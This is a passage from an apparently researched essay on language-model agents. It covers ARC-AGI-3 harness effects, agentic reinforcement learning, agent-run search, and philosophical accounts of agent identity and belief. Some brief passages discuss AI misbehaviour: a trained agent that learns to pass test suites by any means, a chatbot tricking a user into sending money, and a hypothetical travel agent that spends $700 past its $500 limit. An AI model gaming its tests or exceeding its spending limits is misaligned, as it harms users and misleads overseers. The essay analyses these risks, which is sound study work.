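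In the Standard harness, the model gets all the information needed to solve each game and decides which notes to carry forward from one action to the next. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation to fit in the context window. Most of what it adds is therefore the model's own earlier thinking, and it contains no clever strategy for playing games.

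OpenAI had found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July. Its report *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

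The same post says OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and with summaries of long conversations, which is a reason to be careful about calling this the scaffold's contribution. The Provider Adapter may help because any agent needs to remember its conclusions. It may also help by restoring conditions the model learned to depend on. To separate these explanations, someone could train a similar model to rely only on short notes and run it in both harnesses. If that model did nearly as well in the Standard harness as with the Provider Adapter, much of Astra's 37-point gap would come from the mismatch with its training.

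According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its official scores by arguing that a standard setup, without provider-specific settings, allows fair comparisons. This is a reasonable aim, but a uniform setup still suits some models better than others. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both results under separate labels. It says the Standard harness tests models under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

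### Comparing Astra with earlier models

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure in its opening claims. Many reports, including TNW's by its own acknowledgement, then compared that figure with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an increase of about 55 points, which the Provider Adapter cannot explain.

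Even the Standard harness changed slightly between March and September. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a change to the default prompt, which now explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. The new wording may account for some of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, but probably not much, because Sol still scored only 7.8% after the change. Spending also differed. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but the Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

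The Sol and Astra results nearly form another two-by-two table. Changing the harness to keep the reasoning and compact the record raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 37. Even without these changes, Astra scored 62.7%, higher than Sol's 38.3% with them. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games and ARC Prize ran Astra on a semi-private set. But it suggests that the new model mattered more than the new harness, though the harness also mattered a great deal.

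Other harnesses supply much more than memory. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its hand-made harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Whoever wrote the harness had evidently solved much of the first game already, so the 97.1% score is a poor measure of the model's ability to learn a new game. ARC Prize excludes task-specific harnesses from its official results for this reason.

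A general set of programming tools falls somewhere between these cases. The PRO-LONG harness let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote different tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize rightly treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, although in this case the model wrote a good part of the scaffold itself. Strands Agents, which makes a harness with similar tools, claims a score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product and needs independent confirmation.

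### One scaffold, seven models

Keeping the scaffold fixed has its own difficulties, as *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) shows with tasks in which the amount of material grows but the assignment stays the same. In one task, an agent has to find final exam dates on a course website and in emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet in order of starting time. Some courses have no exam, and some announcements are irrelevant. The researchers generated versions of 15 such tasks that required reading between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens. Seven models, all in a ReAct scaffold, attempted 75 tasks at each length.

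| Model | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Medium | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 78.7 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Opus completes a much larger share of tasks than the other models when there is little to read, but it falls behind GPT-5.2 at 128,000 tokens and also behind Gemini at 256,000. Part of the reason is that the scaffold cuts off the oldest text when the context window is full, which affects models with smaller windows more. Opus has a window of 200,000 tokens, half the size of GPT-5.2's, so it loses material sooner and has to call its tools again to recover it.

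Gemini's window holds over a million tokens, yet it did worse than GPT-5.2 at every length, so window size can't be the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues also found that once the material exceeded about 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read, and missed information because they didn't search for it. The models also forgot instructions and altered facts while copying them.

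The researchers tried several additions to the scaffold. Some removed old tool results or summarized the history. Others gave the model a memory tool or let it write a program that called several tools and processed their output, so that less of it had to enter the prompt. These additions could raise success rates substantially, but the gains depended on the model. A memory tool, for example, helps little if the model doesn't save the right information, and frontier models generally gained more from the additions than open-source models did.

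### How training in the loop works

All of these comparisons leave the weights alone. Agentic reinforcement learning changes them by rewarding the model for success on tasks that it carries out over many turns with tools. A simple version works as follows:

1. The developers pick a task, such as a program with failing tests, and run the agent on it several times. The model samples its output at random, so the runs differ.
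2. They score the outcome of each run, for example 1 if all the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't.
3. They subtract the average score for that task from each run's score. The result, called the advantage, is positive for runs that did better than average.
4. They adjust the weights so that the text the model wrote in the better runs becomes more likely, and the text it wrote in the worse runs becomes less likely.
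5. They repeat this with the adjusted model on many other tasks.

In the notation used earlier for the loop, with r(i) for the score of run i, this is:

```
A(i)    = r(i) − average of r over all runs of the task
weights ← weights + η · Σ_i A(i) · Σ_t ∇ log P(a_i(t) | s_i(t))
```

∇ log P is the direction in which to move the weights to make a piece of text more likely, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Methods used in practice also limit how much each update can change the model.

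Suppose two of eight debugging runs succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each successful run has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed run has an advantage of −0.25. If the model ran the tests again before finishing in both successful runs but in only one of the failures, the update makes a final test run more likely. Final test runs only have to be more common in successful runs than in failed ones for this to happen, and neither the score nor any other part of the training process has to refer to them.

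The method crudely gives every step in a run the same credit, so a pointless web search in a successful run also becomes more likely. Over many runs this tends to average out, because pointless searches occur in failed runs too. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes one such training process, for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The scaffold is based on ReAct and has two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages. The researchers first trained the model for 1,000 steps to imitate example runs. They then trained it on about 6,000 samples, with eight runs per question and up to 100 agent steps per run. To improve on a single score for the whole run, they added step-by-step guidance from a teacher, a copy of the model that they refreshed every 50 training steps.

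They trained the model only on the text it wrote itself, meaning its thoughts, commands and final answers. It received search results and web pages as context, but training didn't reward it for predicting them, as pretraining would have. After agentic training, the network still assigns probabilities to tokens, but in the model's own turns those probabilities no longer predict what some author would have written next and instead serve as a rule for choosing actions.

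### How a rule in the code becomes a habit

In an older coding agent, a programmer might have written three rules into the loop: ask for a plan first, run the tests after every edit, and retry up to three times if they fail. If developers instead train a model in a loop where it can choose to plan, run tests or retry, the runs that include these steps will tend to succeed more often. Training then makes the steps more likely, and eventually the programmer may be able to delete the rules. In the earlier notation, the behaviour has moved from U, the scaffold's update rule, into P, the model's distribution over outputs.

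The word "scaffold" implies temporary support. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the term to developmental psychology and to Lev Vygotsky, who distinguished between what learners can do with help and what they have made their own. A fixed model's high score in an elaborate scaffold is assisted performance, which the paper attributes to the model and the scaffold jointly. To find out whether the model itself has learned the behaviour, researchers have to change its weights and then test it without the scaffold.

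*SkillScaffold* (2026) describes a training experiment in which the scaffold first lets the model attempt a task unaided. If the attempts fail, the scaffold usually inserts a written skill, a piece of advice on how to handle such tasks, and the model tries again. This helps because the model learns nothing from a task when every run fails. The success rate in the later runs was 21.1 percentage points higher on tasks where all the unaided attempts had failed, but 2.3 points lower on tasks the model could already do every time.

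The researchers then picked training tasks on which the written skills had helped an early version of the model, and gave the same tasks to later versions without those skills. Success without the written skills had risen by 29.6 points on ALFWorld, the simulated house used in the ReAct experiments, and by 65 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The gains were 19.7 points on WebShop and 16.6 on τ²-Bench, though the confidence interval for WebShop reached zero. So the later versions could do much of what the early one had needed the written skills to do. Some of the improvement might have come from ordinary practice on the same tasks, so the experiment is better evidence that the ability is now in the weights than that the written skills put it there.

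The opposite test is to restore a scaffold that the agent has been running without. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a search agent that learned to work within a limited number of searches. The full scaffold reported the agent's remaining budget and prompted it to reason in a fixed structure. After training, the agent ran without this scaffold, and restoring it left accuracy almost unchanged. The paper concludes that the model had learned to track its budget itself. This is plausible, since the agent also stopped early when it was confident. But the result would be the same if the model had simply learned to ignore the budget messages.

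A model's habit may also depend on the loop in which the model learned it. *PACEvolve++* (2026) discusses an earlier system, ThetaEvolve, that trained a model to improve programs during an evolutionary search. Training worked better when the model kept seeing the changing collection of programs the search had produced than when it always started from the same program. This fits OpenAI's account of ARC-AGI-3, in which models trained to keep their reasoning did badly in a harness that discarded it.

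### How much of a search one agent can run

When a scaffold runs an evolutionary search, a programmer has decided in advance which candidates to keep, when to test them and what to do when progress stops. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) contrasts this with letting an agent read the history of the search and decide what to do next. The programmer's control is explicit but rigid, while the agent's is implicit in its behaviour. ReASearch directly tests how far the agent's control can replace the programmer's.

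Li and colleagues gave a model tools for testing a candidate solution, editing it, running Python code and keeping a file of lessons, and let the model decide which tool to use next. They applied the same basic scaffold to 14 tasks, including improving another model's instructions, writing programs for mathematical problems, and improving the code that trains a neural network. With this scaffold, the model matched or beat specialized search systems on most of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the prompts it wrote raised GPT-5's score from 35.6% to 53.3%. GEPA, a leading method for improving prompts, reached 42.2% with the same number of calls to GPT-5.

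The transcripts contain many decisions that a programmer would normally have written into the search. In one run on Terminal-Bench, the agent had a prompt that scored 63.6% on its validation tasks. It made three changes at once, and the score fell by three points. It worked out that a narrower search command was missing files, restored the earlier prompt exactly, and added only one sentence. The score rose to 71.2%. The scaffold had no rule requiring the agent to return to an earlier version.

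In another task, the agent had to place 12 points in a square so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. It found that its best arrangement was symmetrical and used that symmetry to reduce the 24 coordinates to two unknowns, which it solved for precisely. The result matched the best known arrangement, while AdaEvolve with the same model reached 78% of the best known value. An evolutionary controller that only requests new candidates has no step for finding such a pattern, although the model might still find it by luck while writing a candidate.

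The budgets were not equal in every respect. For the programming tasks, the researchers counted only calls to the official evaluator, and ReASearch could run Python without limit between them. In the prompt and program tasks, over 70% of its tool calls were to Python. Its score on ARC-AGI-2 fell from 50% to 32.5% without Python and to 39.2% without its memory. Both scores are still well above AdaEvolve's 12.5%, so the agent's control of the search seems to account for a good part of the advantage, though some of it came from being able to run experiments that didn't count against the budget.

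The title, *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, somewhat overstates the results. ReASearch has no fixed procedure for choosing candidates, but its scaffold does a lot to guide the search. On the machine-learning tasks, the scaffold repeats the goal, the best result so far, the last 20 experiments and the recorded lessons in the prompt at every turn. It inserts a warning after three evaluations without progress and another after seven. The instructions also set out a basic cycle in which the agent has an idea, edits the code, runs it, and keeps or discards the change.

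A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, indicates how much the scaffold may matter, because both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions with the same content.

| Task | Claude Code | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model (loss, lower is better) | 0.974 | 0.976 |
| Image classification (% correct) | 78.6 | 84.0 |
| Atari game Q*bert (game score) | 1,250 | 4,500 |
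| Simulated robot control (reward) | 3,986 | 5,267 |

ReASearch and Claude Code did equally well on the language model task, and ReASearch did better on the other tasks shown. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to ReASearch's repeated display of the search's current state. Claude Code had to choose to look up its earlier results, and an agent that is stuck may fail to do so when it should. The explanation is sensible, but they didn't test it by removing the repeated display from ReASearch, and the two systems also had different tools.

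Li and colleagues did not train the models. They moved decisions from the scaffold's code to the model at run time, and the models already had the habits their developers had given them. When the weaker open-source model Kimi-2.5 ran in the same scaffold, it raised another model's Terminal-Bench score from 3% to 8%, compared with 23% when Sonnet ran in it. How much of a search an agent can take over therefore depends on the model.

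Researchers still use outside control. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), published two months later, combines agents that can run their own experiments with a conventional population of candidates, an archive and periodic exchanges between groups. It also tests a version without the agents' freedom to analyse results, and reports model costs as well as evaluations, which makes it easier to see how much that freedom helps.

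### What is left of the non-agentic predictor

Older arguments against treating language models as agents relied partly on the models' lack of memory and of any channel to the world. Models still lack both on their own, and Astra's lower score in the Standard harness shows how much worse a very capable model can perform when it gets back only some of its thinking. But the code that supplies the memory and the channel doesn't have to contain any plan for the task.

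The other part of the argument was that pretraining doesn't favour outputs for their effects. This still describes base models well, and a base model in a simple ReAct scaffold is the clearest example of an agent built around a non-agentic predictor. AutoGPT was a less clear example because it used GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. But that training mostly rewarded good replies, and the scaffold had to supply the persistence.

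The description is wrong in an important way for a model trained in the loop. Developers have selected its outputs for their results over many turns, and the model carries the resulting tendency to plan, check and try again into any scaffold. Outsiders can't easily determine how much of the recent progress comes from this training. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. The Decoder considers reinforcement learning a plausible reason for Claude Opus 5's large gain on ARC-AGI-3, but notes that Anthropic hasn't explained it.

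Nearly all of these experiments measured how well an agent performed, not where its goals came from. A calculator would raise an agent's score on arithmetic without making it any more goal-directed. A model that has learned to check its work may do so only to serve the goal in the prompt, or it may also have learned to seek something that training happened to reward, such as passing a test suite by any means. The scores in this section can't distinguish these possibilities. Cotton-Barratt had hoped that agency would enter only through the readable scaffold, but this is no longer a safe assumption for models trained in the loop.

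## What should be called the agent, and whether it has beliefs

One language model produced the behaviour of all 25 characters in Smallville. A reader could reasonably count 25 agents in that village, or one, or none. The count matters because goals and beliefs have to belong to something. If Isabella wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, that desire could have belonged to the language model, a fictional character, or the whole arrangement of model, scaffold and files.

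### Four candidates

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the model and its scaffold together are the agent, and that the beliefs belong to this whole system. They ask whether an AI system could have a life that goes well or badly for it, and their main example is the Smallville characters. They compare the model to the cerebral cortex because it does most of the cognitive processing, but on its own it can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. In their view, the files record what the agent believes and wants, and the scaffold's code makes those records affect its behaviour.

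A second answer is that the agent is a character and the model only plays it. Janus, in *Simulators* (2022), compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does but are not a person and have no desires. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, develops a related idea using the game of twenty questions. A person who plays properly picks an object at the start, but a model may never pick one. When the user gives up, the model names something that fits its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits. On this account the model keeps many possible characters open, and each new piece of text narrows the range. A scaffold can narrow it much further, for instance by having the model write the object in a file before the first question. The paper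 does not use "role play" to reassure readers, since someone whom a chatbot tricks into sending real money is harmed even if the chatbot was only playing a part.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give the boldest answer, that ChatGPT itself is a full cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then add that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. They claim only that each step is reasonable without strong evidence to the contrary, and they leave out consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* notes that this breadth is unusual, since most people in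 the debate argue about one mental capacity at a time. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take a more piecemeal approach, arguing that models meet key conditions of several theories of internal representation and separately examining dispositions to act.

Someone could accept every step of Cappelen and Dever's argument and still doubt that the model is the agent. A user sees an answer on a screen. The model produced it from a prompt that contained the transcript and probably some hidden instructions, so the answer is equally consistent with the agent being a composite or a character. Cappelen and Dever say that their conclusions don't depend on ChatGPT's inner workings, which makes it hard for them to say which part of the system has the mind. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, denies that a pure language model is an agent. He calls such models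 "agent smoothies" because they blend the writing of so many people.

The remaining answer is that nothing here is an agent in the full sense. Its nearest current defence in philosophy may be an argument about language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. Their argument is not about agency as such, but it would greatly weaken the case that the composite has beliefs, because the model writes much of what is in the files. A researcher wrote the sentence that gave Isabella her party, so it would have meaning, but the reflections that the model later wrote about her would have none and could hardly be her beliefs.

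In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. Experiments on language agents are therefore unlikely to settle all of these disputes.

### Counting agents

The answers come apart when someone shares, swaps or copies the pieces.

Suppose two coding agents use the same model but have different goal files. One agent's goal is to rewrite the date function, and the other's is to leave it alone. On the composite view, these are two agents that share a part. On the role-play view, one actor is playing two roles. If the model is the agent, there is only one agent, and it both intends and refuses to rewrite the function without noticing the conflict. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the model has different intentions in different conversations. This answer has some support in their view that an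 AI system's environment helps determine the content of its goals, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention in a reply to critics. But then the agent's intentions depend on more than the model.

When a company upgrades a coding assistant, it moves the agent's files to a different model. If the model was the agent, a new agent has inherited the old one's notes. If the agent was a character, a different model now plays the same character. Defenders of the composite view cannot easily say whether the agent survived, because one component stayed and another changed. The continuity of the files suggests that it did, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's comparison with the cortex suggests something closer to a brain transplant. Changing the model could also change behaviour. The Smallville researchers suspected that instruction tuning had made Isabella too agreeable, so a less agreeable model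 might have read the same file and turned down the Shakespeare reading.

In the last case, someone copies an agent's files and runs both sets on the same model. The two composites start with the same memories and an equal claim to be the original. They can't both be identical to it, because then they would be identical to each other, and their records differ within a few turns. Derek Parfit discussed a human version, in which surgeons transplant the halves of one brain into two bodies. He concluded that psychological continuity matters more than strict identity. If the model is the agent, copying the files doesn't create a second one.

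| What the agent is | One model, two goal files | Same files, new model | Files copied, both run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The composite | Two agents | Unclear | Two agents after the copy |
| A character | Two characters | The same character, if the new model plays it recognizably | One character that splits as the records diverge |
| The model | One agent | A different agent | One agent |
| Nothing, in the full sense | None | None | None |

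The composite view's unclear answer counts against it but doesn't refute it. A football club that replaces its players raises the same difficulty, and people still find it useful to say that the club won. What they count as the same club depends on why they are asking. A developer deciding which agent's permissions to revoke will probably want to count composites, while one who finds a dangerous tendency in the weights needs to know about every agent that uses the model.

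### The man in the room

Much of the case for the composite follows the pattern of an older dispute. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese symbols and an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble and pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. He doesn't understand any Chinese, so he concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

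Defenders of artificial intelligence gave what Searle called the systems reply. They said that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the boxes and the paper on which he keeps track of his work, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. The same reply applies to the argument that a language agent can't have goals because its model forgets everything between calls. That conclusion follows only if a whole can't have a property that one of its parts lacks. Schuurmans's proof that a model with memory can be computationally universal is a clear counterexample, though computational universality is not a mental property.

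The systems reply removes an objection, but it does not show that the model and loop together understand anything. Anyone who argues that the combination is the agent still needs positive evidence. The debugging loop provides some, because it persists toward its goal and can be redirected to a new one. This supports attributing the goal to the combination, at least if having a goal means pursuing it steadily.

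Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man in the room memorizes the rulebook, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The entire system is then inside him, Searle argued, yet he still understands no Chinese. Agentic reinforcement learning does something similar to a model when it moves habits of planning and checking from the scaffold's code into the weights. If training moved all of these habits, little would distinguish the composite of model and scaffold from the model alone, though the record of a particular task would still be stored outside the weights.

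Some philosophers replied that if Searle memorized the Chinese room's rulebook, his body would support two minds, each with its own beliefs and unaware of the other. He would say no if asked in English whether he speaks Chinese, but fluently answer yes if asked in Chinese. On the composite view, something similar happens when one model runs with two goal files.

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a different argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998), that part of a person's mind can be outside their head. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address there and sets off too. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed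 that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

They did not want every phone book to count, so they listed features that make the notebook special. A text store in a language agent has some of them:

- **Otto relies on the notebook constantly and rarely acts without it.** AutoGPT's goals pass easily, because the scaffold put them in every prompt. A searchable memory passes only if something regularly searches it.
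- **He can get at the information easily.** Khan and Lipizzi's agents had travel requirements in their stores that the search never returned, so those entries do badly here. Otto would have the same trouble with a notebook full of duplicates.
- **He automatically accepts what he finds.** Models often do this with retrieved text, perhaps too readily.
- **He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there for that reason.** A lesson that the model wrote might pass if writing counts as accepting, but a goal that a user typed in does not. Clark and Chalmers were themselves unsure whether to require this.

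There is therefore a stronger case for counting a goal that appears in every prompt as part of the agent's mind than for counting most of its memories. But Otto had a mind before he bought the notebook, and it is much less clear what in a language agent corresponds to Otto. If the model has no mind, the files have nothing to extend, and anyone who attributes a mind to the composite must rely on the systems reply, which says that a whole can have a mind even if none of its parts does. Cappelen and Dever think the model does have a mind, so they could use the Otto argument directly and say that the model's mind extends into the files.

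Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind is not the same as being part of one. They joked that a pencil thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replied that nobody was claiming the pencil thinks, and that a single neuron doesn't think either but can still be part of a system that does. This seems right, but it leaves open the hard question of when a connection is close enough. A file that the scaffold consults on every turn is a much better candidate for being part of the agent than a website the agent reads once.

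Adams and Aizawa also argue that genuine thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper have meaning only because people agree on how to read them. Sentences in a text store look like marks on paper. But a scaffold could add "it is false that" to every sentence before saving it and strip those words out before the model sees it. The agent would behave exactly as before, even though every stored sentence, read as English, would mean the opposite of what the agent acts on. So what a stored sentence contributes to the agent depends on how the system uses it as well as on what it means in English. That gives the sentence some meaning within the agent, although the model can use it only because it learned English from people.

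### Stored sentences under three theories of belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review the main philosophical theories of belief and desire and find that agents like those in Smallville satisfy most of them.

Most philosophers of mind probably hold some representational theory, on which believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right causal role. Jerry Fodor set three conditions for such states: they must have content, so that a belief can be true or false; they must have causal powers; and everyday generalizations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that a memory stream meets these conditions. Fodor thought people think in an inner code, a language of thought, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents that language is English.

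This theory also explains why the sentence "The date function returns UTC" can be a goal under one heading and a fact under another, because the scaffold gives it a different role under each. It is less clear that the agents meet the theory's conditions about causes and generalizations. Some entries never reach a prompt, so they cause nothing. And according to everyday psychology, people who want to go to a party and know when it is will usually plan to go, yet four characters told the researchers that they were interested in Isabella's party after leaving it out of their plans. People forget parties too, and Fodor asks only that the generalizations be largely true, but these agents still fit the theory less well than their labelled files suggest.

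Dispositional theories don't require an agent to store a sentence to believe or want something. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite how Isabella organized her party as an example. Her conduct fits the description, though they overstate it when they write that she invited every resident, since half of the others never heard about the party.

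But if belief depends on dispositions, the files lose their special status. Yuriko's remark that her neighbour wrote *The Wealth of Nations* drew on the weights and not on her file, but on Stalnaker's theory a disposition to say such things is still a reason to credit her with the belief. Tom, who planned to discuss the election at a party but wasn't sure the party was happening, is harder to classify. Eric Schwitzgebel's version of the theory allows borderline believers. It also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so on his account an agent without consciousness would be a borderline believer at best.

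Daniel Dennett argues that if we can predict a system's behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", whatever is inside it. He calls this approach the intentional stance. To avoid giving beliefs to thermometers, he requires that the stance explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a designed device. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* applies this idea to language models and concludes that the stance is practically indispensable for evaluating them by their behaviour.

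That requirement gives different results for different agents. Isabella's many conversations make little sense without reference to the party. But an AutoGPT agent that has run the same failed search nine times will probably run it again. We can predict this from the nine identical searches already in its transcript, whereas if we assumed that it wants the file and has learned that the command doesn't work, we would predict a new approach. The agent qualifies as a believer while its work is going well, but the case weakens when it gets stuck.

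In other work, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave open whether language agents can respond to reasons. When an agent drops a belief after reading contrary evidence, it may have recognized that the evidence counts against the belief, or the new text may just have made different words more likely. Buckner notes that language models often switch back and forth between incompatible opinions if a user keeps telling them they are wrong. A person who did that would seem to be responding to pressure rather than to reasons.

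The other question comes from Timothy Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to learning from reward. When people get what they want, it changes what they are inclined to do later. Nothing comparable happened in Smallville when guests arrived at the party, because the model's weights stayed the same. If Schroeder is right, the sentence stating the goal was not a desire. Models that developers train in the loop do have a history of reward, but that reward was for results such as passing test suites and usually has no connection to the sentence in today's goal file. On Schroeder's theory, anyone looking for such an agent's desires would then have to look at its training.

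### A voice without the rest of the mind

Buckner proposes that a language model corresponds to one part of a mind, the inner speech with which people talk themselves through a task. He begins with a disagreement between the psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Jean Piaget about why young children talk to themselves. Piaget thought it was an immature form of conversation that children outgrow. Vygotsky thought it helps them direct their attention and solve problems, and later becomes silent inner speech. For example, a child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears. The rhyme reminds the child what to do next, but the child still has to tie the laces.

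Buckner argues that a pure language model lacks memories of its own past, steady goals, senses, imagination, emotion and the self-control needed to stick to a plan. A chatbot can reply angrily to an insult, but no grudge remains if the insult is deleted from the prompt. He suggests combining the model with components that supply what is missing. In Google's Inner Monologue robot, a language model makes the plans while other components describe the scene and check whether each action worked. They all add English sentences to one prompt. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and hinted at the problem, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

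The other parts of a mind can use its speech only if they can understand it. In AutoGPT, almost nothing can interpret the agent's English except the same model on its next call, since the parser recognizes only a fixed list of commands. The robot fits Buckner's picture better because its other components act on the sentences or contribute their own.

He also thinks such systems could begin to set their own goals, which he regards as a significant step toward agency. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated kitchen combined things it had already done into new projects, such as cooking two orange ingredients or making a vegetarian meal. Nobody had given it these specific goals, but a programmer had built it to invent projects, so whether the goals were its own in a deeper sense is debatable.

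Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, gives language a larger role, arguing that only AI systems with extensive training on natural language reason well across many subjects. He explains this by how much language compresses. Half a minute of poor-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3. If he is right, a model does a good deal of general reasoning by itself, and "inner speech" understates its role. Buckner disputes the idea that all thought is inner speech, citing research on people who report having very little of it. They do worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but show no clear deficit in switching between tasks. He concludes that inner speech is one tool for thinking among several.

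### Conditions that never hold together

These theories are mostly about whether an agent has a given belief or goal at all. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, ask whether all the conditions that make up an agent's identity hold when it acts. They use "identity" to mean things like the agent's name, role, goals and constraints, and they translate each into a concrete condition on the scaffold, such as certain words being in the prompt or a setting being switched on.

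Suppose a travel agent's identity consists of a goal, to book the cheapest flight, and a constraint, to ask before spending more than $500. At step 1 the prompt contains the goal and some search results but not the constraint, and the agent buys a ticket for $700. At step 2 the user asks about its spending rules. The scaffold retrieves the constraint, which displaces the goal from the prompt, and the agent states the rule correctly. The goal and the constraint were each in the prompt at one of the two steps, but never at the same time.

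Perrier and Bennett express this with a symbol from modal logic. Write ◇p for "p holds at some step in the interval". Then:

```
◇(p and q)  implies  ◇p and ◇q
◇p and ◇q   does not imply  ◇(p and q)
```

If two conditions hold at the same step, each of them holds at some step. The converse fails in the travel example, where p is the presence of the goal and q is the presence of the constraint. Perrier and Bennett say this logic is standard, and their contribution is to turn it into a measurement. They divide a log of the agent's run into intervals and compute two scores. Weak persistence is the share of intervals in which every condition holds at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all of them hold at the same step, so it can never be higher than weak persistence. If the goal is present only on even-numbered steps and the constraint only on odd-numbered ones, any interval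 of two or more steps contains both, but never at the same step. Weak persistence over such intervals is 1 and strong persistence is 0. The agent could still get full marks on a test that asks about its goal and its constraint in separate questions.

Adding memory can supply missing conditions, but a long retrieved passage can push the standing instructions out of the prompt. The prompt may also be too small to hold all of these instructions. If a scaffold has 600 tokens for them and each takes at least 200, at most three can be present at once, so an agent defined by four never has its complete identity in the prompt. Older agent programs avoided this problem because they kept beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores and consulted them together.

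Perrier and Bennett contribute to a debate about machine consciousness, in which theorists disagree over whether the ingredients of a conscious moment must all be present at once, like the notes of a chord, or can be spread over time, like the notes of an arpeggio. They don't take a side, but they warn that an agent can describe a stable self even when the conditions behind that description never all hold at the same time.

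Requiring everything at once is too strict as a general account of identity. A person choosing lunch need not have her name, her job and her marriage vows in mind to remain the same person. The requirement makes much more sense for a goal and the constraint meant to limit it. One of the definitions also conflicts with the paper's own example. The definition treats a memory condition as met when the entry is in the store, while the example treats an entry that is stored but not retrieved as inactive. The argument needs the stricter reading, which requires retrieval. The paper has no measurements from real agents, so we don't know how often the two scores differ in practice.

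The scores also leave out the model. Every condition concerns the prompt, the memory, the retrieved documents or the settings, so moving the travel agent's files to a different model would produce the same scores for the same sequence of prompts. The new model might ask before spending $700, or it might read the rule and buy the ticket anyway.

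## The argument that written beliefs and desires make an agent safer

When an agent keeps its goals, notes and plans as sentences, the people responsible for it can instruct it in ordinary language and read what it is about to do. Within two weeks of AutoGPT's release, Herd hoped this would make such agents easier to understand and direct. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then argued for this view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023).

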